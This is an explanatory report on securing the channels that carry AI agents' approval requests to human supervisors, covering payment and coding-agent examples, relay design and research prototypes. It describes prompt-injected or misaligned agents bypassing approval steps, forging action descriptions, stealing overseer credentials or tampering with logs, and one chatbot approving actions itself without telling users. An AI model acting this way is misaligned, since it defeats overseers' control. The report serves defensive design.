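# The oversight channel as an attack surface in AI agent deployment

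## What an oversight channel is and what it must guarantee

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as sending email, editing files, running commands and paying bills. The people responsible for an agent rarely watch every step. They see what the agent and the software around it report, and they make decisions when asked. An oversight channel is everything that carries information from an agent to the person supervising it and carries that person's decisions back. The supervisor sees only part of it, such as a dialog box or a message on a phone. The channel also includes servers, accounts and stored passwords.

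The framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one control and safety layer within a larger system of risk management. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Most research on oversight examines how well people do it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examines whether the oversight itself is secure. It argues that oversight adds a new attack surface, meaning a new set of points at which someone hostile can get in or interfere. Securing oversight is becoming more pressing as agents take on more important work. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with five partner agencies and noted that organisations increasingly build agents into mission-critical environments.

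### One payment, from request to execution

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads a €4,200 bill from a supplier and prepares a bank transfer. The company requires the finance manager to approve any payment above €500.

An AI developer typically runs the model on its own servers, and the manufacturer supplies the instructions. The model produces a structured request to use its payment tool, with an amount, a payee and an account number. The request goes to the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions and can hold them back. The harness runs on the manufacturer's or the agent vendor's computers. It checks the payment against the €500 rule and pauses it.

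Next, the harness sends an approval request to an approval relay, a service that forwards the request to another device or app and returns the answer. A messaging company, the agent's vendor, or the manufacturer's own IT staff might operate the relay. The request appears on the finance manager's phone, where the makers of the operating system and the app together control what the screen shows. The manager is the approver, the person whose answer decides whether the action goes ahead.

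If the manager approves the payment, the relay carries the answer back to the harness, which releases the payment. A connector then submits the transfer to the bank. Connectors are software that gives the agent access to outside services, usually with a stored credential. If the manager says no, the harness drops the payment. It should also drop the payment if no valid answer arrives in time, which engineers call failing closed.

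The control plane sits above all this and is the system that configures, instructs, updates and stops agents. The company's administrators use it to set the €500 limit and to list who may approve. Anyone who can raise the limit to €50,000 doesn't need to forge the manager's answer, but the control plane is easy to forget when drawing the path of a single request.

In the set-up above, the harness checks that answer, so the bank has to trust the harness. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the check at the service that performs the action, here the bank, and assumes that the agent may control the entire machine it runs on. This gives stronger protection, but the service has to change its software, and a company that wants the same protection for local files needs an isolated local service to guard them.

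The arrangement also assumes that the agent has no other way to pay. Weng (2026) calls this total mediation in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, meaning that every consequential action either passes through the checkpoint or does not happen. This assumption is hard to meet. In experiments across three settings, Breckenridge and colleagues found that hostile text could get agents built on as many as seven of ten models to bypass an approval step.

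### Five guarantees

Banks have had to solve a version of this problem for human customers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how payment providers must confirm that a payer agreed to an electronic payment. Companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems can be exempt if regulators accept those systems as equally secure. Several of the regulation's requirements apply to agents almost word for word.

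*Truthful display* means that the request shows the real action. The finance manager has to see €4,200 and the account that will receive it. "Pay the March bracket invoice" is not enough, because the wording would be the same whichever account received the money. The regulation requires providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to protect the displayed information from alteration at every stage. Payments are an easy case because the amount and the payee are most of what the payer needs to know. An agent may instead request approval for a command whose effect even a programmer would have to work out.

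*Authorised answer* means that the approval comes from the person entitled to give it. For payments, the provider must ask for at least two elements drawn from what the payer knows, has or is (such as a fingerprint). The resulting code must be impossible to forge, and the provider must block further attempts after at most five consecutive failures. These rules were developed out of concern that the wrong person might answer. With agents, the answer might not come from a person, which is why approval-binding requires that a service accept an approval of a message only if a person was shown that message and approved it.

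The third guarantee, *single-action binding*, is that the answer applies to that action only. Under the regulation's "dynamic linking", the authentication code is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either voids it. The provider may accept each code only once. Without the link to amount and payee, approval of €4,200 for the bracket supplier could release a different transfer, and without the single-use rule it could release the right transfer twice. Breckenridge and colleagues' formal model covers the link but not repetition, so designers have to add a one-time value to the message wherever a repeat would do harm.

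*Availability* means that the channel works when someone needs it. Failing closed limits the harm when an approval can't get through. If the relay goes down, the harness holds the payment and the manufacturer perhaps owes a late fee. But failing closed doesn't help when a supervisor's order to stop fails to arrive, because the agent carries on. Cryptography does little to prevent this. Breckenridge and colleagues classify the links between parties by whether an adversary can read messages, forge them, do both or do neither, and on every type of link, including those they label secure, the adversary can still delay or drop messages. A design can therefore prove exactly who approved what and still leave the supervisor unable to reach the agent.

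*Containment* is the guarantee that a compromised channel can do only limited harm. It assumes that the other four guarantees will fail at some point. If the bank itself caps the agent's account at €10,000 a day and pays only suppliers on a list, forged approvals can cost at most that amount each day, and the money goes to a known supplier. The payment rules apply the same principle. Providers may skip the authentication step for remote payments of up to €30, but only while the running total stays within €100 or the payer has made no more than five such payments in a row. Another article requires the other authentication elements to stay reliable if one is breached. A cap gives no protection if the same compromised console can lift it, so containment depends on who controls the limit as much as on its size.

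None of the five guarantees ensures that the approver pays attention. Both Weng and Breckenridge et al. exclude this from what they try to prove, so a manager may still misread an accurate request or approve it out of habit. Ditz et al. do consider the human side, and take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer understands the system, can intervene in it, controls their own actions and has the right intentions. An approver who has taken a bribe fails only the last condition and passes every technical check. Containment is the only one of the five guarantees that still helps against such an approver.

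### Two older ideas

The first three guarantees have a long history in computer security. A trusted path is a route between a person and a system that other software can neither imitate nor alter. Langweg and Kristiansen, in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction*, give the familiar example of Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows, a key combination that takes the user to the genuine login screen. They also explain why people need such a thing. Two machines can authenticate each other with cryptography, but a person cannot do cryptography in their head and has to rely on the local computer to show the truth and pass on the reply. A separate device with its own screen and buttons would solve the problem, they write, at the cost of buying and distributing it. One result they cite suits approvals well: a trustworthy display plus a single trustworthy bit of input is as good as fully trustworthy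 input. An approver's yes or no is exactly one bit. (The term has since widened. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of protected computing hardware, engineers now also use it for a secure link between such hardware and a device, with no person at either end.)

The other idea, "what you see is what you sign", comes from electronic signatures. Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, requires the signing system to display everything the user is about to sign, in a form the user can perceive and understand. White text on a white background breaks this rule, and so does a document whose content changes with the date. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan is strictly false, because a signer never sees the bits being signed, only one possible representation of them. Scheibelhofer's paper already grants much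 of this, and requires only that different presentations of a document convey the same meaning. The objection is more serious for agents, because the agent itself often chooses the representation. Weng tries to extend both older ideas to agents with consent integrity, the property that the action a person approves, as truthfully shown, is the action that executes.

### Why the channel attracts attackers, and who they are

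An attacker who takes over the oversight channel can influence every agent connected to it, while one who takes over only the manufacturer's invoice agent gets whatever that agent can reach. Ditz and colleagues note that overseers must be able to intervene in the AI system, so their accounts necessarily carry more authority than the system does, which makes their logins high-priority targets. Whatever an intruder does with a stolen login is recorded as the legitimate overseer's work.

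An intruder's authority depends on which part of the oversight channel they control. Someone who controls only the approval path can release actions that agents have already proposed, while someone who controls the control plane can give the agents new instructions. The second intruder has much the same power as one who has seized a remote administration tool, which administrators use to run commands on many machines.

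Four kinds of adversary matter, and they differ mainly in where they start.

An outsider starts with no legitimate access to the system. Ditz and colleagues mention criminals seeking a ransom and foreign governments targeting infrastructure. Outsiders may trick an approver into giving up a password, bribe or threaten the approver, or flood a server until it stops responding, so they mainly threaten authorised answer and availability. If they can also alter messages in transit, they threaten truthful display and single-action binding too, which is why Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption among their basic protections. How much damage one stolen login can do depends on containment.

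Encryption in transit does much less against a compromised relay or vendor. If the relay decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the next leg, whoever controls the relay can change what the finance manager reads, invent an approval, attach a real approval to a different payment, or deliver nothing. This threatens the first four guarantees at once, and also containment, because one vendor may serve thousands of companies. If the manager's phone can check the request independently and the answer carries proof that the relay cannot produce, whoever controls the relay can no longer forge messages, though they can still withhold them.

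The third adversary is the company's own agent, misled by prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instructions sit in content the agent retrieves, such as a document, a ticket or a web page. Nobody has a complete defence, and *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP calling it an "unresolved problem". In the payment example, a doctored invoice might persuade the agent that the supplier has changed banks. If the approval request shows the new account number, the channel has worked as intended and an alert manager can catch the fraud. The agent threatens truthful display if it also writes the description the manager reads,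 single-action binding if it can change the payment after approval, and authorised answer if it can reach the mailbox or session in which approvals arrive.

A misaligned agent pursues objectives its developers and users did not intend, without any outsider prompting it. Ditz and colleagues cite research suggesting that current models are capable of such scheming, and warn that an agent with badly secured tools might obtain an overseer's credentials and act in the overseer's name. A misaligned agent threatens the same guarantees as a misled one. If its access reaches that far, it also threatens availability and containment, since it might limit the overseer's power to intervene or tamper with the logs. Filtering hostile text out of invoices does not prevent this, because a misaligned agent's behaviour does not depend on that text.

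Breckenridge and colleagues treat the misled agent and the misaligned agent as a single adversary with full control of the machine it runs on. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the attacks in their own experiments succeeded without such control. It is still a sensible standard for judging a design, because if an agent with full control cannot forge an approval, a merely confused agent cannot either.

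## How an approval request travels through a relay

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and edits files and runs programs on the developer's own machine. When an action needs permission, Claude Code opens a dialog and waits, so a developer who goes to lunch may come back to find that it stopped two minutes after they left.

Permission relay lets the developer answer approval requests from a phone. It is part of channels, a feature Anthropic offers as a research preview with plugins for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. A channel is a small server program that runs on the same machine as Claude Code and passes messages between it and a chat app. Below, "the bridge" means this program.

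Fewer requests now reach a person. Anthropic (2026) made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on three of its paid plans from 14 August. In that mode, an automatic classifier judges many actions a person would otherwise approve. The relay carries requests that still open a dialog.

### The four steps

Suppose a developer at the manufacturer has asked Claude Code to tidy the company's website, and Claude Code proposes deleting a folder of old product photos.

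First, Claude Code opens the dialog in the terminal and generates a request ID of five random letters. It gives the bridge this ID, the name of the tool, a description of the action and a preview of the tool's arguments. For a shell command, the preview contains the command. The language model doesn't choose the ID, but it often writes the description. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the description of a shell command is the one the model wrote or, if it wrote none, the command itself.

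Second, the bridge turns these fields into a message and sends it to the chat app. Whoever wrote the bridge decides how much to include. The sample code in that earlier version sends the tool name and description but not the preview, so an approver using it would usually see the agent's description of the command but not the command itself. This is a reason to generate the display independently of the agent.

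Third, the developer replies with yes or no, plus the ID. If the reply is in any other form, such as "approve it" or "yes" without the ID, the bridge passes the text to the agent as ordinary chat and the request stays open.

Fourth, the bridge converts the reply into a verdict of "allow" or "deny", and Claude Code applies the verdict only if the ID matches an open request. The verdict covers only that action. If nobody answers, the session waits and the photos stay where they are. This fails closed but leaves the agent idle. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that immediately denies actions that would otherwise wait for approval, so the agent can continue with other work.

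The relay never carries requests to trust a project or to use an MCP server that a project supplies. Only someone at the terminal can answer those. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, and a channel is itself an MCP server.) These decisions have much broader effects than permission to delete a folder, because they affect which settings and outside programs the session will use. If the relay carried these requests too, someone who had taken over the developer's phone could let new software into the session as well as approve individual commands.

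### Who may answer

Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through a channel can approve or deny the agent's actions. Security therefore depends almost entirely on the bridge correctly identifying who sent each reply. The bridge keeps an allowlist of account IDs and silently drops messages from any other account.

The list has to contain people, not chat rooms. A group chat message carries a sender ID and a room ID, and everyone in the group shares the room ID. If the bridge checked the room ID, any of the group's 40 members could approve the deletion. The mistake is easy to miss when a developer tests the bridge in a private chat, because no one else is there to approve the request.

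On Telegram and Discord, accounts are added to the list by pairing. The developer sends the bot any message, the bot replies with a code, and the developer approves the code in the Claude Code session. The bridge then adds the account's ID to the list. A stranger who finds the bot can get a code but can't enrol, because they can't approve it at the terminal. Pairing also means the developer doesn't have to look up and copy an account number. However, it verifies who controls the account only at enrolment, so anyone who later steals the account will still be on the list.

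The iMessage bridge skips pairing for the developer's own account. It reads the developer's addresses from the Messages database on the computer and lets them through automatically. The developer adds any other contacts by hand.

After installing a bridge, the developer still has to name it each time they start a session to turn on the relay. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must first enable channels for the organisation. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code has sent permission requests only to servers that it registered as channels for that session, so a server that the developer connected for another purpose doesn't receive them.

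A remaining weakness is that anyone the developer adds to the allowlist to ask the agent questions can also approve its actions. An attacker who steals one listed account can therefore request an action and then approve it. Anthropic advises listing only people trusted with both powers. That advice is sound, but a team still can't let ten people talk to an agent and only two approve its actions.

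OpenClaw, another agent that takes instructions through chat apps, partly separates the right to send commands from the right to approve them. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, only designated approvers can decide on Discord and Telegram, while on Slack, Matrix and Microsoft Teams anyone allowed to send the agent commands can also approve from the same chat. This separation once failed on Discord, where, according to OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, users who could send commands but were not approvers could still approve pending ones and so release them on the host machine. A separate approver list only helps if the software checks it on every route by which an answer can arrive, and OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.28 by applying the list to text commands too.

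### What the approver reads

Even when the sender check is correct, the approver still depends on the text in the message. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a flaw, which Anthropic fixed in July, where certain characters could make a relayed preview look different from the action it described. Even a careful approver could therefore agree to the wrong action. Claude Code now cleans the description and the preview before it passes them to the bridge.

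Some of the characters are invisible. Others change the direction in which text runs, which writers need when they mix Arabic or Hebrew with English. In an English command, a direction change can make the letters appear in a different order from the one the computer reads. Claude Code neutralises both kinds, as well as characters that resemble quotation marks and angle brackets. These lookalikes matter because readers use quotation marks to tell where one part of a command ends and the next begins.

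Claude Code also reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to a single space, so that a long blank stretch can't push the important part of a command off a phone's screen. A minor drawback is that the approver no longer sees exactly the text that will run. For example, the preview loses Python's indentation, which is part of a program's meaning.

Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, the preview of a long command stopped after about 200 characters. The rest never reached the phone, even though the harmful part could easily come last. Claude Code now relays up to 3,500 characters in full. For anything longer, it sends the start and the end, with a marker between them giving the number of characters left out. The limit applies separately to each main field of the tool's arguments, so a long file body doesn't crowd out the file's name.

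The middle of a very long command is still missing, but the approver knows that and can deny the request or read the rest at the terminal. Anthropic has since adopted a stricter rule elsewhere in Claude Code. Since 30 October 2026, the screen for approving recently blocked actions has not let developers approve any action they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it all. Applying the same rule to the relay would be safer, though approvers would have to return to their desks more often.

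The terminal has also had display problems. In August, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let tabs or invisible characters hide part of a command in the local approval dialog. A developer who returns to the desk to approve a command no longer relies on the chat app, but still relies on Claude Code to display the command correctly.

An approval message ends up in a chat history on another company's servers, and the command in it may contain a password or an access key. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code has replaced recognisable keys with the word "REDACTED" in brackets. To keep the command, file and destination visible to the approver, it never masks text containing shell syntax or the characters of a file path or web address. Some secrets get through as a result. Anthropic lists secrets without a recognisable prefix and secrets that contain spaces or line breaks, such as a private-key block. A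 team that handles such secrets should assume they may appear in the chat history.

Claude Code does all this cleaning before the bridge receives the text. A bridge that serves several developers may receive uncleaned text from anyone running an older version. Anthropic tells bridge authors to treat both fields as untrusted unless they control every copy of Claude Code that connects.

### What the request ID can and cannot do

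The ID has five letters, each from an alphabet of 25, so there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs. Anthropic leaves out "l" because people can mistake it for a 1 or a capital I on a phone.

Repeats are more likely than that figure suggests because any two requests in a session can have the same ID. A session with 1,000 requests has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Dividing by 9,765,625 gives an average of 0.051 matches per session, so the probability of at least one match is 1 − e^(−0.051), or about 5%. The probability is only about 0.05% with 100 requests, and it passes 50% at roughly 3,700.

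A repeated ID could do harm if an answer arrived late. Suppose the developer replies yes to deleting the photos, but the phone has no signal, so the message waits. Meanwhile, a colleague denies the request at the terminal. Later the agent asks to delete the customer database, and that request happens to get the same five-letter ID. When the phone reconnects, the old yes would match the new request. Claude Code prevents this by refusing every channel verdict that carries an ID it has issued more than once in the session. Someone then has to answer the second request at the terminal, but this is a minor inconvenience because repeats are so rare.

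The ID matches an answer to a request but doesn't establish who sent the answer. It appears in the message, so everyone who can read the chat knows it, and the bridge and the chat company handle it too. A 50-letter ID would make repeats practically impossible but would not fix this weakness. Unlike the authentication code in the EU payment rules, a Claude Code ID is a random label that carries no information about the photos or the developer.

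An ID alone can't ensure that an action stays the same while its request awaits approval. If an approver takes 20 minutes to answer, a script that the agent asked to run may have changed in the meantime, and the approval would release the changed script even though the ID matches. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, its working folder and its environment settings. For commands that run a script, it also tries to tie the approval to a snapshot of the file, and it denies the action if it can't identify exactly one file. Pending requests expire after 30 minutes by default, which limits the delay. However, approvers can also choose "allow-always", which gives up single-action binding for convenience.

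### First answer wins

The terminal dialog stays open while the request is on the phone. Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other request. Anyone who controls either the phone or the terminal can therefore approve an action.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the terminal at some point in a year, a 2% chance that one controls the phone, and the two events are independent. The probability that at least one endpoint is compromised is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. If Claude Code required approval from both, an attacker would need to control both, and the probability would be 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, which is about 150 times lower.

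The second figure depends almost entirely on the two risks being independent. A developer who uses the same password for both devices, or keeps them in the same bag, makes the risks dependent. If every intruder who got into the terminal also got into the phone, the probability of losing both would be 1%. Claude Code's design comes close to this case. The bridge runs on the developer's machine, so someone with full control of that machine could supply both the local answer and the "remote" one. Requiring two answers there would protect against a stolen phone but leave the 1% risk from the machine. To get close to 0.02%, something outside the machine has to check the second answer, as in Breckenridge and colleagues' design.

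Requiring both answers also takes longer than accepting the first, because the request has to wait for the slower one. A developer with a phone and a desk terminal would have to return to the desk for every request, which defeats the purpose of the relay. If two people held the endpoints instead, and each independently had an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance of getting at least one answer in that time would be 96% and the chance of getting both would be 64%.

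Accepting an answer from either endpoint seems reasonable for deleting old photos, but waiting for both is probably worth the delay for a large payment or a change to a live database. A design could also let either endpoint deny a request while requiring both to approve it. An intruder on the phone could then hold up work but couldn't approve anything alone. Under the present rule, a developer at the terminal who wants to deny a request has to do so before the intruder approves it, and the intruder's software can answer faster than a person can read.

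### What the chat platform must be trusted for

Many products send approvals through Slack, the workplace chat service. n8n, a tool for automating office workflows, does this in two ways. By default, it sends a message with buttons that open a web page. According to n8n's *Approvals*, the links are signed so that nobody can alter them, but anyone who has the link can respond, and n8n has no way to identify who clicked. A newer option, still in preview, keeps the decision inside Slack, records who responded and accepts answers only from listed approvers. If the administrator leaves the list empty, anyone who can see the message can approve the request, which in a Slack channel means every member. In both versions, the first decision is final.

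The newer option relies on Slack's signature, which uses a secret that Slack shares with each app. When someone clicks a button, Slack combines the time with the full text of its notice to the app, uses the secret to compute a code from them, and attaches the code. The app repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the notice came from someone who holds the secret and that nobody altered it on the way. Slack also advises rejecting notices more than five minutes old, which stops anyone from replaying an old click.

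A valid signature confirms that Slack attributes the click to a particular account, but it doesn't show who clicked. Slack writes the user's ID into the notice, and the signature covers whatever Slack wrote. Someone else may be holding the phone or using a stolen login. Chat SDK's *Approvals*, a guide to a toolkit for building chat bots, therefore overstates the check when it tells developers that the user ID "really is the person who clicked". The app also holds the same secret as Slack, so anyone who can read the app's stored settings could produce a valid signature. That may include the agent if both run on one machine. Unless the developer names approvers, the toolkit lets anyone who can see the approval card decide. The guide recommends naming approvers for anything consequential.

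Telegram and Discord hold a similar position in Claude Code's relay. The bridge asks the platform for new messages and relies on it to identify who sent them, so the sender check is only as good as the platform's account security. The platform also has to show the approver the bridge's text, report the approver's answer, and deliver both promptly. The verdict that reaches Claude Code contains the ID and "allow" or "deny", and nothing in it depends on the words the approver read. If someone inside the platform replaced "delete the customer database" with "delete old photos" and kept the ID, a developer who meant to approve deleting photos would approve deleting the database. The sender would be listed and the ID would be valid, so none of the safeguards above would catch the change.

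A vendor can carry approvals in its own app instead of through a chat company. GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) announced such a service in May for Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent. Only the account that started a session can view or control it, and an enterprise can also require the controlling device to have signed in through the company's own login system. As in Claude Code, the first response counts. OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. The user scans a QR code shown on the computer, confirms that both devices use the same account and workspace, and completes any extra login step the account requires, such as a passkey. A settings page on the computer lists the connected devices.

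These apps remove the problem of strangers in a group chat and make it harder to enrol the wrong person, but the vendor now handles the login, the display on the phone and the delivery of the answer. Copilot CLI sends conversation messages, records of tool use and permission requests to GitHub, and collects remote commands from it. Besides answering requests, remote users can give the agent new instructions and change its working mode, though some commands, such as the one that allows every action, are not available remotely. Someone who takes over the account can therefore direct the agent in these ways as well as approve its requests.

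## Showing the approver the real action

In many products, the agent writes the description that the approver reads. The finance manager sees "Pay the March bracket invoice" because the agent chose those words, and nothing on the screen comes from the payment order. This is convenient while the agent works properly, since language models are good at putting technical actions into plain language. But once someone has misled the agent, the manager is relying on it to report its own misbehaviour. Weng starts from evidence that a compromised agent can forge such descriptions in deployed assistants, and so does *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026). According to Weng, the vendors who received that evidence classed the problem as outside the threats their products address.

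Showing the raw action instead solves only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can be accurate without showing what the script does.

An approver needs a readable description that doesn't come from the agent, so other software has to work out what the action does.

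### What consent integrity requires

Weng breaks consent integrity, the match between what a person approves and what executes, into four conditions:

1. Trusted software computes what the approver sees from the action itself, ignoring anything the agent wrote about it.
2. The display includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if someone has encoded the action to obscure it.
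3. The display and the answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent can't draw on the screen, cover it or answer for the approver.
4. No other action runs under that approval.

For coding agents, the facts in the second condition include which outside servers a command contacts and whether it runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, destroys anything permanently, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the project's folder.

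This second condition is harder to meet for agents than for electronic signatures because an agent's action often reaches the operating system as a low-level instruction that few people could read. The agent would normally explain the instruction, but it is the component under suspicion.

No software can explain every action. The standard example is a compiled program whose source code nobody has. Weng therefore defines a weaker version of consent integrity, relative to a particular analyser, the software that works out what an action does. Only the second condition changes. It now requires the display to include every security fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and to mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyser can't classify.

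The aim is to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs even though the display neither showed the relevant fact nor gave a warning. The display may warn that a command's effects can't be determined, but it should never present a dangerous command as safe.

An analyser that marked every action uninspectable would satisfy the weaker definition, which rules out false reassurance but doesn't require the display to be useful. A buyer therefore has to ask how often a given product marks actions uninspectable.

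### The mediator and the hash check

Weng's design puts a mediator between the agent and everything the agent can affect. The mediator intercepts each action, generates a description from it, collects the approver's answer, and runs the action only if it matches what the approver saw.

In the payment example, the mediator would read the payment order and show the manager the amount, the payee and the account number. It could also show the agent's sentence about the March invoice, labelled as the agent's unverified text.

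The match relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even one digit changes the hash. The mediator first puts the action into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and only one way to write each value. Without this step, "4200" and "4,200.00" would produce different hashes for the same payment.

Suppose the order is for €4,200.00 to the bracket supplier's account, which ends in 3301, and its hash begins with 9f2c. The manager approves the order, and the mediator records the approval against that hash. The agent then submits the payment for execution, but a doctored invoice has led it to change the account to one ending in 7786. The mediator computes the hash again and gets one beginning with 41d8. The hashes differ, so the mediator refuses the payment. To pay the second account, the agent has to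 make a new request, and the manager will see the new account number.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that goes slightly further by storing the approved action and executing the stored copy, so a version that the agent resubmits never runs. In their simulations, the gateway never let a substituted action through, while approvals with no link to a specific action always did.

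The hash alone doesn't stop a payment from running twice, so each approval still needs a one-time value. A designer also has to cover two other limits:

- The hashed record must contain the destination itself. If it contained only "the supplier's usual account", another system would look up the number later, and a change to the address book would redirect the money without changing the hash. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway deals with the equivalent problem for files by working out a file's full location before hashing.
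- A matching hash doesn't mean the payment is right, because a doctored invoice may have misled the agent before it made the request.

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, includes the analyser, the display text and the hash check. It doesn't include the trusted path or the total mediation that would stop an agent from acting without the mediator. Weng specifies both but assumes they are in place, and the bypasses in Breckenridge and colleagues' experiments suggest that these are large assumptions. Weng also tested the prototype with a stand-in program instead of a commercial agent. Kodathala and colleagues built more of the trusted path, with a gateway on a separate machine and a card on the user's phone. The next section discusses the questions raised by using a phone's display.

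### Silent passes and excess prompts

Weng tested the prototype analyser on two collections of commands that other people had compiled. One catalogues 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary system tools. The analyser flagged 1,197 of them (90.0%) and let the rest pass without a warning. It identified a specific danger in 405 of the flagged commands and marked the other 792 uninspectable, so about two-thirds of its warnings informed the approver only that it couldn't assess the command.

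The other collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use, drawn from 6,503 tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of the examples uninspectable. It would have prompted for approval on 95.9% and let the rest run. Some of those prompts were reasonable, because normal use includes actions that should require approval, such as deleting files. Weng therefore treats the 87.0% as the better measure of needless interruption.

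Both results come largely from a single list of trusted tools, whose actions may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. Every silent pass went through a tool on the list. Most of the uninspectable commands, 83.4% of the whole collection, got that label only because their tool was not on the list.

Suppose an agent uses a tool 100 times a day, and the analyser recognises nine out of ten harmful uses of it. Adding the tool to the list spares the approver 100 prompts a day but lets one in ten harmful uses through unseen. Removing it has the opposite effect. Better analysis helps a little, and one round of improvements cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that a mediator can't bring both prompts and silent passes close to zero if it only examines actions before they run.

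Neither percentage predicts the rate in real use. The collections count each example once, whereas a real agent probably does most of its work with a few common tools. If those are on the list, the approver will see far fewer prompts than 87.0% suggests. The 10.0% may understate the risk, because attackers would look for the abuses that pass rather than pick from a catalogue at random. The prototype also missed none of the 22 malicious test cases that Weng wrote. But an earlier version had scored perfectly on its author's own tests while missing common abuses, which is a good reason to discount any vendor's results on tests the vendor wrote.

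A mediator could instead ask only about the actions most likely to matter. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each additional prompt. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the system never asked, 35% when it always asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions that the selective rule allowed without a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking depends on how quickly the approver tires, which the researchers had to assume.

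Commercial products tend towards the extremes. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Even with its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. Users who wanted something in between had few options, though these products change quickly. The researchers also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

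A system can ease the trade-off by letting the action happen somewhere harmless and showing the approver the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and keeps or discards the changes. YoloFS requires approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

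On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without. The interaction count leaves out the final review, so the comparison somewhat favors YoloFS. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 interactions, by running commands in a restricted environment and asking the user only when a command needed to leave it.

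Zhong and colleagues also prepared 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage after seeing a list of changed files, and reversed it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the original files stayed intact because nobody had yet accepted the changes. The experiment didn't test whether a user would have spotted the problem in the final review.

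This approach suits commands that change files, which are hard to describe in advance but can often be staged. It doesn't remove the need to ask before a payment, because a company can't inspect a completed bank transfer and then discard it. A sensible system would probably use both methods.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Another version of the display problem arises when an agent works through a web browser. The website sets the label on each button, so a button marked "Save draft" may submit a payment. An approval prompt that repeats the label can mislead the approver even if the agent is honest.

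Irshad and colleagues built the Verifiable Action Card into a working browser. It has five components:

- Provenance fencing marks text from the web page as untrusted, to distinguish it from the user's instructions.
- An action descriptor reads the recipient, amount, destination and any attached file from the form that the browser is about to submit.
- The confirmation card shows these details in the browser's own frame, which the page can't alter, and makes refusal the default.
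- A risk gate identifies actions that commit the user to something. It raises a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if the task didn't call for any such action.
- Execution binding checks the outgoing request against the approved recipient and amount, and stops it if either has changed.

The last component covers less than Weng's hash of the whole action. This suits web pages, which often change in small ways between approval and submission.

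The researchers tested the card on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. They ran five models, which they describe as open-weight although Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is proprietary. The pooled results cover 293 trials:

| What happened before a commitment | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
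| Ordinary prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary prompt achieved very little. The card stopped every attack, and no legitimate tasks failed after a refusal. The card hardly reduced the number of confirmations.

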